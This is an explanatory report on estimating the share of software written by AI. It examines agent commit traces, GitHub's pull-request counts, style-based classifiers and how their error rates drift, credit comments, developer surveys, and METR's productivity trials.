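| Package collection | Repositories with agent instructions | Commits that disclose AI |
|---|---|---|
| NuGet (Microsoft's .NET) | 40.5% | 6.8% |
| Maven (Java) | 16.1% | 1.6% |
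| PyPI (Python) | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 2.5% | 2.0% |

NuGet has thirteen times npm's rate of instruction files but less than twice its rate of disclosed commits. Microsoft also accounts for most of NuGet's lead, since repositories under its various accounts supplied 2,716 of NuGet's 2,842 disclosures. Commits or pull requests are therefore a better starting point for estimating how much code agents write, with the adoption rate as background.

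AI World (2026) tracked a million critical open-source repositories and found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

### Work that leaves no trace

A developer can remove nearly all of these marks. Claude Code has a setting that stops it signing commits, and some developers use guidance files to tell the agent never to sign. Others let the agent edit files but commit the changes themselves, so the history names only them. Searching repositories for these marks also misses code written with completion tools and chatbots, which leave none.

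The April study found indirect evidence that a lot of agent work goes undetected. The median commit without an agent trace added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. Nothing suggests that people write commits nearly three times as long in new projects, and Robbes and colleagues call the jump implausible. They suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many.

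| Lines added per commit | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Older projects, no agent trace | 10 | 42 |
| New projects, no agent trace | 29 | 116 |
| New projects, agent trace | 42 | 156 |

If people in new projects write commits of the size in the first row, hidden agents write commits of the size in the last row, and sizes in each group follow a log-normal distribution, then the middle row is a mixture of the other two. Agents must then have written about 70% of its commits to produce a median of 29. Solving for the upper quartile of 116 also gives about 70%, which mildly supports the assumed distribution. The first assumption is the weakest, because young projects add whole files for the first time and so would have larger commits than old projects even if nobody used AI. The true share is probably below 70%, but project age would need to have a very large effect to bring it near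 zero.

Hidden work also distorts comparisons over time, because tools keep changing the marks they leave. Cursor used to store its rules in a single file but later changed this. AGENTS.md began as Codex's file, but by November 2025 nineteen agents had adopted it, so its presence no longer identifies the tool. Claude Code had no pull-request workflow until 29 September 2025. Before then, a public site that tracked agents' pull requests had no data on it, although it was the most widely adopted agent according to the companion paper. A researcher using an old list of marks would wrongly conclude that one tool's use had collapsed and another's had suddenly begun. The remedy is to update the list and rerun it over the whole history, so that the new rules also apply to old months.

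### GitHub's own count

As the platform's operator, GitHub can also count activity in private repositories. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report published on 28 October, found that agents produced the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. According to EconoTimes, the report's activity totals generally include private repositories, and GitHub says that activity picked up around June as models and agent tools improved.

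This share classifies pull requests by who started them. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the share doesn't measure lines of code, and that GitHub treats the agent use it detects as a minimum. A person may have rewritten an agent's draft before anyone merged it. On the other hand, 87% of agents' pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of the others.

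The published numbers also give an approximate count of pull requests with no detected agent. For March, one sixth of 110 million is about 18 million. Dividing each count of agent pull requests by its share gives the total, and subtracting the agent pull requests leaves the rest.

| Pull requests opened | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafted | 18 million | 110 million |
| Agents' share | 17% | 40% |
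| All | 108 million | 275 million |
| No detected agent | 90 million | 165 million |

The September total is a maximum, because the share was "more than" 40%. Two outside numbers fit the reconstruction. Claw Times (2026) cites a count by the news site The Information of more than 17 million agent pull requests in March. GitHub charts that Simon Willison describes on his weblog show 220 million merged pull requests in the latest month, which is a believable 80% of 275 million. The merged count also means that the September total can't be far below 220 million.

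So while agents' pull requests grew sixfold, the others grew by about 80% in six months. Because GitHub rounds its figures, the growth could be between 50% and 110%. That is very fast for work supposedly done without agents. In the year to September 2024, when coding agents barely existed, GitHub recorded 402 million merged pull requests, or 33.5 million a month. If 80% of pull requests were merged then too, people and ordinary bots were opening about 42 million a month. The September 2026 figure of 165 million is about four times that.

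Some of the increase must be agent work that GitHub did not detect. How much depends on what people would have done by themselves.

| Assumption about September 2026 | Pull requests without an agent | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub detected every agent | 165 million | 40% |
| The rest stayed at March's level | 90 million | 67% |
| The rest stayed at the level of 2024 | 42 million | 85% |

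The first row is too low and the last is probably too high. GitHub has gained users since 2024, and ordinary bots open more pull requests as the number of repositories grows. People who use a chatbot or a completion tool may also finish more changes and open more pull requests, which would be AI-assisted but not drafted by agents. Still, agents' true share would be under half only if people and ordinary bots opened more than 137 million pull requests in September, over three times the 2024 rate. Agents probably drafted most of the pull requests on GitHub that month.

 

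An independent clue comes from how pull requests describe themselves. Louis Abraham sorted their descriptions into eight ways of writing, in a project that Gruber (2026) links to the repetitive wording of Claude. One of the eight made up 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 and 45% by the middle of 2026, when GitHub's detected share lay somewhere between 17% and 40%. People also ask AI to describe changes they made by hand, so this doesn't settle how much code agents wrote. It does suggest that AI had a part in more pull requests than the explicit marks reveal. (The next section deals with classifiers that look for AI's style in the code itself.)

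If GitHub began detecting more agents between March and September, some of the rise from 17% to 40% would reflect better detection. Anyone fitting a growth curve to the two points should allow for that, and for the possibility that the figures understate the rise because developers hid agents more often as they came to rely on them.

### How little of this is public

Outside researchers see only a small part of the activity that GitHub counts. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to coding agents over their whole history, 83% of them to Claude Code. The report warns that its units differ by agent. It counts Codex by pull requests and Replit's agent by the commits that Replit's software saves after every prompt, so the 83% is a poor guide to market share.

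Amplifying also publishes daily counts of public pull requests, which use the same unit for every agent. Between May and October 2026, Claude Code averaged about 90,000 per weekday, Codex 28,000 and Cursor 11,000. With Copilot, Devin and Jules, the total was about 138,000 a day, or some 4 million a month. GitHub detected 110 million agent pull requests in September. Even if the public count that month was twice the average, outsiders could see only about 7% of those GitHub detected.

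Most of the agent contributions that these studies miss are probably in private repositories, where companies keep their products. GitHub may also recognise agents by signals that outsiders don't have. The studies of public projects cover a small and unrepresentative part of the world's software, and they don't show whether a bank or a car maker uses agents as heavily as a popular open-source project does. The available figures weakly suggest that agents' share is higher in private code. Agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in AI World's critical open-source repositories in May, while GitHub's count for the whole platform had reached 17% two months earlier. But the two counts use different detection methods, and maintainers of critical packages may be especially cautious.

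### Comments in which developers credit AI

A different kind of search can find the work of chatbots and completion tools. Some code comments, which are notes that the computer ignores, say where the code came from, such as "generated by ChatGPT". Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, looked for such comments in Python and JavaScript. They combined 16 names of AI tools with 6 verbs, such as "generated" and "suggested", and 4 connecting words, such as "by" and "with", in two word orders, which made 480 queries.

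GitHub's search returned 66,960 matches. The study discarded those outside comments, traced each remaining comment to the commit that introduced it, and kept those from December 2022 to March 2026. That left 35,361 comments in about 13,000 repositories.

The method has a clear advantage over traces of agents because a developer can credit any tool, including one that leaves no mark. The comments also show what the AI did. In a sample of 500 comments that two people read and classified, the AI had written working code in 387 and supplied knowledge or a concept in 50.

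Counting these comments, however, is nearly useless for measuring how much code AI writes. The 35,361 comments come to fewer than 900 a month, while Claude Code alone signed 2.6 million public commits in one week of March 2026. Almost nobody who accepts a suggestion from a completion tool writes a comment about it, and the few who do may be unusually careful or unusually doubtful about the code. GitHub's search also returns at most 1,000 files per query, so the most common phrases hit that limit and a count would understate growth for the most popular tools.

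False matches are common too. To collect 500 genuine comments, the researchers discarded 173 others, about a quarter of those they read. Some of the discarded comments credited a human programmer named Claude.

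## Recognising AI-written code by its style

Few developers credit a chatbot in a comment, and completion tools leave no mark in a project's history, but AI-written code may still have a recognisable style. Models tend to name things, write comments and arrange steps in habitual ways, and a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) can pick up those habits. As *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) states, such detectors assume that AI-written and human-written code differ in identifiable ways. That assumption worked well for the models of 2023 and 2024 but has since become less reliable.

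The main study of this kind, *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), measures the share of Python functions that AI wrote. A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as checking whether a password is long enough. It is long enough to show a style and small enough that it often has a single author.

### Building the detector

The researchers needed functions whose authorship they knew. For human code, they took Python functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. Because programming styles change, they added human solutions from the 2022 and 2024 versions of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. According to the study's 2025 preprint, which describes the method in more detail, the human collection contained 4,000 functions.

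The researchers made an AI counterpart for each human function so that both sets of code covered the same subjects. If the human examples had mostly handled databases and the AI examples had mostly sorted lists, the classifier could have learned to recognise the subject instead of the author. One language model described in English what each human function did, including its inputs and outputs, and a second model wrote a new function from that description alone. A single model doing both jobs might have kept too much of the original. According to the preprint, the models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

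The classifier builds on GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code. GraphCodeBERT turns a function into a list of numbers based on its text, its comments and how data passes between its variables. An added layer converts those numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. The researchers trained the whole network on 80% of their examples and tested it on the rest.

The classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on the test examples. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen AI function higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test examples came from the same sources and the same three models as the training examples, so the 0.96 describes how well the classifier performs on code like that in its training data.

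The researchers then gathered more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers had made to open-source Python projects from 2019 to 2024. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the United States, and the other 60,000 came from samples of 2,000 a year in each of five other countries. The commits contained 5 million qualifying functions, or about one for every six commits. According to the preprint, a function qualified only if the commit changed more than 80% of its lines. Small edits, such as a minor bug fix or three suggested lines accepted into an old twenty-line function, therefore added to neither the numerator nor the denominator of the share.

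### What the study found

At the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US developers contributed. The article also gives figures for France, Germany and India. The Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, adds figures for Russia and China in its announcement, *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*.

| Country | AI's share of Python functions, end of 2024 |
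|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

Among US developers, those who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, against 27% for the most experienced. The study found no difference between men and women. (Some articles still quote the preprint's figures, 30.1% for the United States and 41% for newcomers. Those come from an earlier version of the dataset, and the published ones replace them.)

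The data stop at the end of 2024, although the article came out in January 2026 and its abstract says that AI "currently" writes 29% of US Python functions. Coding agents spread only in 2025, so the 29% describes the period of chatbots and completion tools and isn't an estimate for 2026. The Complexity Science Hub's title also leaves out the country, the language and the restriction to open-source projects. The study examined only Python, which makes up about 17% of the code on GitHub by the estimate the article uses.

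Daniotti and colleagues argue that their result may hold more widely because it is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own code. This is weak support, because Microsoft gave a range of 20% to 30% without explaining it, and many different results would have been consistent with that range.

### From the detected rate to the true share

A detector makes two kinds of mistakes. It misses some AI functions and flags some human ones, so the fraction it flags is not AI's share. The preprint derives a correction. Let the true positive rate be the fraction of AI functions that the detector flags, and the false positive rate be the fraction of human functions that it flags. Then

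detected rate = share × true positive rate + (1 − share) × false positive rate

and solving for the share gives

share = (detected rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of functions, with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 8%. AI's share is (30 − 8) ÷ (85 − 8) = 22 ÷ 77, or about 29%. In a batch of 1,000 functions, AI wrote about 286, of which the detector flags 243. People wrote the other 714, of which it flags 57.

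These rates are illustrative, but they fit a detector of this quality. If the scores of human and AI functions both follow bell curves of the same width, a ROC AUC of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 8% imply a true positive rate of about 86%. The ROC AUC can't go into the formula, because it is neither a true positive rate nor a false positive rate. The "Average Rate of True positives" of 0.95 in the *Science* article probably doesn't belong in the formula either. In the same place the preprint has an average precision of 0.97, which is another measure of how well the detector ranks functions.

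The correction matters most when AI's share is low. Without it, this detector would have attributed 8% of functions to AI in 2020, when almost no code came from AI. Old code is also a useful check, because almost everything a detector flags in commits from 2019 is a false positive.

The preprint applies the correction to every share it reports, and Daniotti and colleagues label the country shares as corrected in the replication data they released in 2026. The 29% therefore needs no further correction.

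A detector can be good at estimating a country's share and poor at judging one function or one person. In the batch of 1,000, people wrote 57 of the 300 flagged functions, or 19%. The preprint estimates each developer's use of AI from eight functions at a time. With the illustrative rates, such an estimate has a standard error of about 21 percentage points, compared with a few tenths of a point for an estimate from 100,000 functions. Chance therefore has little effect on a country's estimate. Its accuracy depends on whether the two error rates are right, and a larger sample doesn't help with that.

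### Why a detector goes out of date

The formula requires the error rates for the code under study. Researchers measure these rates once, on a fixed set of examples, so they may become outdated as the code changes.

Newer models write code in a different style, which can lower a detector's true positive rate. If that rate falls from 85% to 60% while the false positive rate stays at 8%, a detected rate of 30% implies a true AI share of (30 − 8) ÷ (60 − 8), or about 42%. Using the old 85% rate would give 29%.

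With those numbers, the outdated correction always gives about two thirds of the true share, so the understatement grows as the share rises. It would give 54% if AI wrote 80% of functions and 68% if AI wrote all of them. A chart made this way would level off below 70% whatever developers did, and a forecaster could easily mistake the detector's loss of accuracy for a limit on AI use.

Daniotti and colleagues tested their classifier on code from models released after their data ended and on code from real conversations with chatbots. It still recognised AI-written code, with somewhat lower accuracy, and retraining it on the newer models' code improved it. The replication data list those models as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, all released by May 2025. These results support the figure for 2024 but are much weaker evidence about code from 2026.

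The way people use models has also changed. In the training set, a model wrote each function from only a short description. An agent in a real project reads the neighbouring files, and often a guidance file, before it writes. Its code probably looks more like the code around it, which would lower the true positive rate even if the underlying model were the same.

People's style changes too, and this pushes the error the other way. A programmer who often reads AI code may pick up its style of comments and names, and someone who learned to program from a chatbot may always have written that way. Both raise the false positive rate. If it rose from 8% to 15% while the true positive rate stayed at 85%, the same 30% flagged would mean an AI share of only 21%.

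| A detector flags 30% of functions | False positive rate 8% | False positive rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate 85% | 29% | 21% |
| True positive rate 60% | 42% | 33% |

The same detector reading could therefore reflect a true share anywhere from a fifth to more than two fifths. The two kinds of drift partly cancel, but they are unlikely to cancel exactly.

The true positive rate is easier to update than the false positive rate, since anyone can have a current model write a few thousand functions and count how many the detector flags. Updating the false positive rate requires recent functions that people certainly wrote without AI, and nobody can be sure of that for recent code in public repositories. The 2018 functions are old enough to be safely human-written, but their age also makes them a poor guide to how people write code now. The HumanEval solutions are newer, but they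 are answers to short puzzles, not parts of working software. A researcher could instead record volunteers programming without AI, or obtain a company's logs of code that its staff typed by hand.

Drift also complicates the comparisons between groups. The classifier learned AI style from three OpenAI models. Chinese developers have had trouble getting access to OpenAI's products, so those who used AI in 2024 may more often have used Chinese models, which the classifier would recognise less reliably. If it detected 60% of AI-written code from China instead of 85%, China's share would be about 18% rather than 12%, still well below that of the United States. The measured gap between newcomers and veterans may be too large, because newcomers are the most likely to have learned from AI, and the classifier would count some of the code they wrote themselves as AI's. Some of the gap is probably real,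 since surveys also find more AI use among people early in their careers.

### Functions that a person and an AI both wrote

The training set contained only purely human and purely AI functions, whereas real functions are often mixed. The formula doesn't account for mixed functions but still returns a number for them.

Suppose AI alone wrote 20% of functions, people alone wrote 50%, and the other 30% are mixed. Suppose also that the detector flags 45% of the mixed functions and that its other rates are the same as before.

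0.20 × 85% + 0.30 × 45% + 0.50 × 8% = 34.5%

The correction turns this into a share of about 34%, which is neither the share of AI-authored functions (20%) nor the share of AI-assisted functions (50%). It also changes if the detector treats mixed code differently, even if nobody works differently. The 29% figure has the same ambiguity. The article's abstract says AI "writes" these functions, while its main text says the classifier identifies code "written with substantial AI assistance", which is the safer wording.

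### How detectors do on unfamiliar code

Recent tests of code detectors are discouraging. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2 million code samples in nine programming languages, with AI code from 77 models. In one test, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then tried them on other languages, on research code and general-purpose software, and on code that differed in both language and type. In another, detectors had to distinguish human code, AI code, mixed code, and AI code made to look human.

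The detectors performed far below what practical use would require, especially on unfamiliar languages and kinds of program and on mixed or disguised code. They were standard detectors trained only briefly, because the aim was to try out the benchmark. A determined team could do better. Orel and colleagues also report that in an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, the best detectors scored above 80%, on a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, when tested on code from models absent from their training data. Detectors may therefore work better on code from a new model than on a new language or a new kind of software.

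The *Science* study avoids the worst of this problem because it trained its classifier on Python functions, mostly from GitHub, and applied it to Python functions from GitHub. The same classifier would not give a publishable estimate for JavaScript. Estimating a worldwide share would require separate training data and error rates for each major language.

In a smaller test, *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) compared three existing detectors with eight general language models that were asked for a verdict. The test used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and seven AI solutions from different tools. Two of the detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled almost everything as AI. They were still right about half the time, because the comparison paired each AI solution with a human one. But they are useless for estimating the share of AI code. They flag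 nearly all human code as well as nearly all AI code, so the denominator in the correction formula is near zero, and the detected rate would be almost the same whether AI had written a tenth of the code or all of it.

This matters for the *Science* study because its preprint describes the method as similar to GPT-Sniffer's. But Daniotti and colleagues used a newer base model and trained it on their own Python data, so GPT-Sniffer's failure doesn't mean theirs would fail too. The test also used only eighteen problems, and its AI solutions came from early chatbot-era tools such as ChatGPT, StarCoder and GitHub Copilot, so they are about as old as the detectors. Despite the paper's title, the test is therefore stronger evidence that detectors fail on unfamiliar material than that they become outdated.

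The accuracy of the general language models varied widely. GPT-5-mini, with no special instructions, judged between 76% and 96% of solutions correctly, depending on which tool had written the AI ones. When Djire told it to look at comments, names and keywords first, the range fell to 43% to 77%. Gemini 3 Flash was right only 8% of the time on one tool's code. A chatbot's answer about who wrote a file is worth very little unless the chatbot has been tested on the same kind of code with known authorship.

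### Comments instead of style

Mao and colleagues identify AI code in real projects by what developers themselves wrote about it, not by its style. The search for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" in Python and JavaScript does the same, but Mao and colleagues cover more languages and filter more heavily.

The researchers combined the names of 11 AI tools with six words such as "by" and "with", then searched GitHub code up to the end of 2025 for the resulting phrases and found 44,616 files. Using a set of rules, they kept 8,268 files in which a comment clearly credited the tool with writing code. They used GPT-5-mini to sort the unclear cases, which added 10,932 files, and people decided the remaining cases, which added 683. Removing duplicates left 19,816 files.

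The researchers also worked out which part of a file each comment referred to. A comment directly above a function normally covers that function, and a comment at the top of a file covers the whole file. This gave 42,792 functions and similar units that AI had probably written. In a hand check of 100 functions, 87 had been correctly identified.

| | Daniotti and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
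| Evidence of AI | Style of the function | A comment that credits a tool |
| Languages | Python | Many |
| Period | 2019 to 2024 | Up to the end of 2025 |
| Code examined | All qualifying functions by the sampled developers | Only code that developers credited to AI |
| Gives an AI code share | Yes | No |

Drift has little effect on the comment method, because "written by Claude" means the same thing whichever version of Claude wrote the code. But the method misses developers who don't say they used AI, so Mao and colleagues don't estimate AI's share of code. They wanted reliable examples of AI code to compare with human code, and for that purpose missing most of the AI code is better than including a lot of human code by mistake.

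Their comparison should caution anyone building a style detector. They matched each AI function with human ones of similar length from the same project and language, written before the project's first known AI commit. They then measured 77 properties, such as length, nesting depth and number of branches. Most differences were tiny. A larger one, the depth of class hierarchies in C++, was 0.22 standard deviations. For bell curves of equal width, a gap of that size means a human example outranks an AI one only 56% of the time, compared with 96% for a ROC AUC of 0.96.

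Still, a network that combines many cues can do far better than any single measure, and these measures capture little about which names and phrases a model prefers. The AI files did contain more comments. But developers had handled the code that Mao and colleagues studied, and the researchers suggest that people revise AI suggestions until the code fits the project. The AI functions in the training set for the *Science* study came straight from the model. A detector probably makes more errors on code that people have edited and committed than on raw output.

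The two methods would work well together. A researcher could run a style detector on the functions that developers credited to AI and see how many it flags, which gives a true positive rate for real, edited code. The matched older functions would give a false positive rate for the same projects. About 13% of the credited functions are wrongly credited to AI, so the true positive rate needs a small correction. If the detector flagged 60% of the credited functions and 8% of human code, the corrected rate would be (60 − 0.13 × 8) ÷ 0.87, or about 68%. This would still be approximate, because developers who credit AI may edit its code more or less than others do. But it would be a better rate to use in the formula than one measured on unedited AI code.

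## Asking developers how much of their code AI writes

Style detectors and searches for marks left by coding agents work mainly on public code. A survey can also cover private code and any tool a developer uses. But the answers are estimates from memory, and small differences in a question's wording change what people are estimating.

### Three surveys and what they asked

Three widely quoted averages come from DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) and JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). All three companies sell software development tools, and JetBrains also has its own coding agent.

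| | DX | Sonar | JetBrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| When developers answered | April to June 2026 | October 2025 | May to July 2026 |
| Who answered | Developers at more than 500 companies on DX's platform | 979 people who had used AI at work in the past year | More than 15,000 professional developers worldwide |
| Code they estimated | Their merged code | Code they committed or contributed | Code they produced for work last month |
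| What counted as AI's | Code AI generated, without major human rewrites | Code AI generated or significantly assisted | Code that agents fully generated |
| Average | 52.7% | 42% | 47% |

Sonar's question is the broadest, because it includes code that people wrote with significant AI help. In October 2025, developers' answers averaged 6% for 2023, 19% for 2024 and 42% for 2025, with forecasts of 55% for 2026 and 65% for 2027. The 2023 and 2024 figures are recollections and the 2026 and 2027 figures are guesses, so a curve through all five points would mostly describe what developers believed in October 2025.

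Sonar left out people who hadn't used AI at work, but this changes its figure little. DX's *AI-assisted engineering* (2025) put the adoption of AI coding tools at 91% at about the same time. If the other 9% had a share of zero, adding them would lower Sonar's figure only from 42% to 38%. The wording matters more. Sonar's figure includes code "significantly assisted" by AI, while DX's figure for those months, which counted only AI-authored code, was 22%. An online summary by Sonar omits "significantly assisted" and says that AI accounts for 42% of committed code, much as the 41% claim came to be repeated without mentioning that it was about Copilot's users.

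JetBrains asked developers what percentage of their code agents had fully generated, what percentage they had written with some AI assistance, and what percentage they had written without AI. Developers chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains replaced each range with its midpoint. The averages were 47%, 38% and 27%, which add up to 112%.

Some of the excess comes from using midpoints. A developer whose agents wrote 94% of the code, with 3% in each of the other categories, enters the average as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, or 111%. Developers may also count the same code twice. If an agent drafts a function and a developer rewrites a third of it, the function loosely fits both AI categories. Scaling the averages to total 100% puts the agents' share at 42%. If all 12 extra points were overcounted agent code, that share would be 35%. The same answers imply that AI had at least some part in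 roughly three quarters of the code.

Commercial interest probably affects what these companies emphasise more than the numbers. Sonar, for example, argues in its report that checking AI code has become the bottleneck, then recommends its own product. But JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 39% of developers use Claude Code at work and only about 9% use JetBrains' own AI tools, a result that doesn't favour the company. The choice of respondents is a bigger concern. DX surveys its own customers, who have already invested in measuring their developers. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers to match the world's developers, including their familiarity with its products. Of the three samples, I would trust JetBrains' most for a worldwide figure.

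### How fast DX's figure rose

DX has published two versions of its quarterly series. The earlier figures come from its 2025 report, Reock (2026), *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, and a June DX newsletter.

| Quarter | As first published | In the July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 22% | 24% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.4% | 34% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 51.9% | 52% |

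The share nearly doubled in one quarter according to the first version, and grew by about half according to the second. The difference may come from averaging. Reock averaged individual developers' percentages, while the June newsletter averaged the answers within each company. If DX then gave every company equal weight, a firm with thirty developers counted as much as one with thousands. The July series is safer to project, since it presumably applies one method to all three quarters.

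The report behind the 22% covers July to mid-October 2025, so the figure predates the stronger models of that November. Reock expected those models to raise the share by more than five points in the following quarter, and suggested that most teams hadn't yet changed how they worked. The jump a quarter later fits that explanation, as does GitHub's count, in which agents' share of pull requests more than doubled between March and September. But DX also lists company mandates to use AI among the causes, and a mandate can lead developers to report more AI-written code as well as to produce more of it.

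### Averaging people and averaging code

Each of these surveys averages developers' percentages, whereas an AI code share describes a body of code. The two differ when heavy AI users also merge more code, as in this invented team:

| Developer | Lines merged | AI's share | AI's lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 |
| Ben | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Chloe | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Dan | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

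The average of the four percentages is 40%, but AI wrote 4,800 of the 8,000 lines, or 60%. In general,

share of all code = average percentage + (covariance of percentage and output ÷ average output)

The covariance is positive when developers with high AI shares also merge more code. It equals the average number of AI lines per developer (1,200) minus the average output times the average AI share (2,000 × 0.40 = 800), which is 400. Dividing that by the average output of 2,000 gives 20 points, which raises the 40% to 60%.

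In late 2025 this correction was tiny. In DX's data, daily AI users merged a median of 2.3 pull requests a week and put AI's share at 24%, while monthly users merged 1.5 and put it at just over 20%. If the two groups were the same size, weighting their answers by pull requests would raise the average from 22% to 22.4%.

By mid-2026 developers differed much more in how much of their code agents wrote. JetBrains sorted its respondents into three groups: 31% were agentic coders, whose agents wrote 84% of their code; 47% were AI-assisted coders, whose agents wrote 40%; and 23% were manual coders, whose agents wrote about 10%. If everyone merged the same amount, agents' share of all code would be 47%, the published figure. If the agentic coders instead merged 65% more pull requests and 741% more lines than the others, the gains that Demirer and colleagues estimated for agents that work alongside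 developers, the share would be 53% counted by pull requests and 73% by lines. The range is wide because nobody asked these developers how much they merged.

DX also has a measure based on logs, which avoids the problem. It averages the AI percentage of all commits, weighted by commit size, according to DX's *AI code percentage*. If DX moved its headline figure from the survey to this measure, the change in weighting alone could make the figure jump.

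### Forgetting AI's work and overstating it

DX warns that its respondents may undercount code from agents that work by themselves. A developer who only approved an agent's pull request may not think of it as "my code". In the hypothetical team's week, leaving out the reporting feature that an agent built alone would cut AI's share from 64% to 28%.

Overstatement is likely where employers reward AI use or set targets for it, as Meta does. An employee with a target of 75% has a good reason to answer 80%. People may also answer an easier question than the one DX asked. DX assumes that respondents think of how often they give work to AI rather than how much of its code they keep, so it interprets the results as the share of coding work that developers delegate. A developer who gives an agent ten tasks and throws away four drafts could honestly report a figure well above AI's share of the merged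 code.

DX's late-2025 data suggest that many answers were imprecise. DX used the tools' own logs to sort developers into daily and monthly users, yet monthly users said AI wrote a fifth of their merged code. Someone who opens the company's assistant about once a month could hardly get that much code from it. Some of them must have used other tools, since DX also found people with no logged use who reported using AI every week or every day. Others may have given a number that sounded reasonable.

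### What METR's trial found about self-reports

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial tested how well developers judge AI's effect on their own work. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded their screens and noted the time they spent.

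The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Before starting, they expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they needed about 119 minutes and thought they had needed 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, as economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

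The trial tested the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects that the developers knew very well. It is weak evidence of how much agents speed people up in late 2026, but the misjudgement is still informative.

To judge how much AI changed their speed, the developers had to imagine doing the same work without it, and they got this wrong. They were better at telling long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Estimating AI's share of code only requires remembering who wrote what, so developers may judge it better than they judged speed. But weeks of daily experience didn't correct their impression. METR's measured times were also self-reports, and these were usable when developers recorded them one task at a time, even though the same developers were badly wrong about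 AI's overall effect on their speed.

METR's follow-up trial had a different problem. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

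These figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR therefore considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. It also found that time records had become less reliable, because developers who used agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited. Developers who run several agents at once will probably find it just as hard to remember how much code each one wrote.

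Wording also affects answers to productivity questions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster. Three differently worded questions about how much more valuable their work had become produced medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had designed two of those three questions to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, which is a weakness of the survey.

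METR has since tried measuring the difference between two models instead of asking about it. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. Nobody had to work without AI or choose a task, which removes the main problems of the follow-up trial. However, because the pilot compares two models, it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it.

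### What surveys catch that logs miss

Developers can report AI code that is missing from their company's logs. DX's log-based measure, for example, misses code pasted from a browser, code from unsupported agents and work on machines without its software, and can count such code as human-written. In Sonar's survey, 52% of those who used ChatGPT for coding did so through a personal account, which an employer's records are unlikely to cover.

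Surveys also show how unevenly developers use AI, which a company-wide percentage doesn't show. About 22% of JetBrains' respondents said that agents generated more than 80% of their code. The figure was 32–35% in China, Japan and South Korea, and around 16% in Europe. Developers who mainly wrote C or C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand. Sonar's survey also asked for developers' opinions, which logs don't record, and found that they considered AI far more effective for writing documentation than for changing existing code.

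### A better question

A better survey would ask about one recent change instead of a whole month or year, for the reason that METR's trial suggests. It could read:

> Think of the last pull request you merged at work, including any that an agent opened. How many lines did it add, leaving out files that a build tool generated? Of those lines, how many did AI write that nobody then changed? How many did AI write and a person then edit? How many did a person write? How many pull requests did you merge last month?

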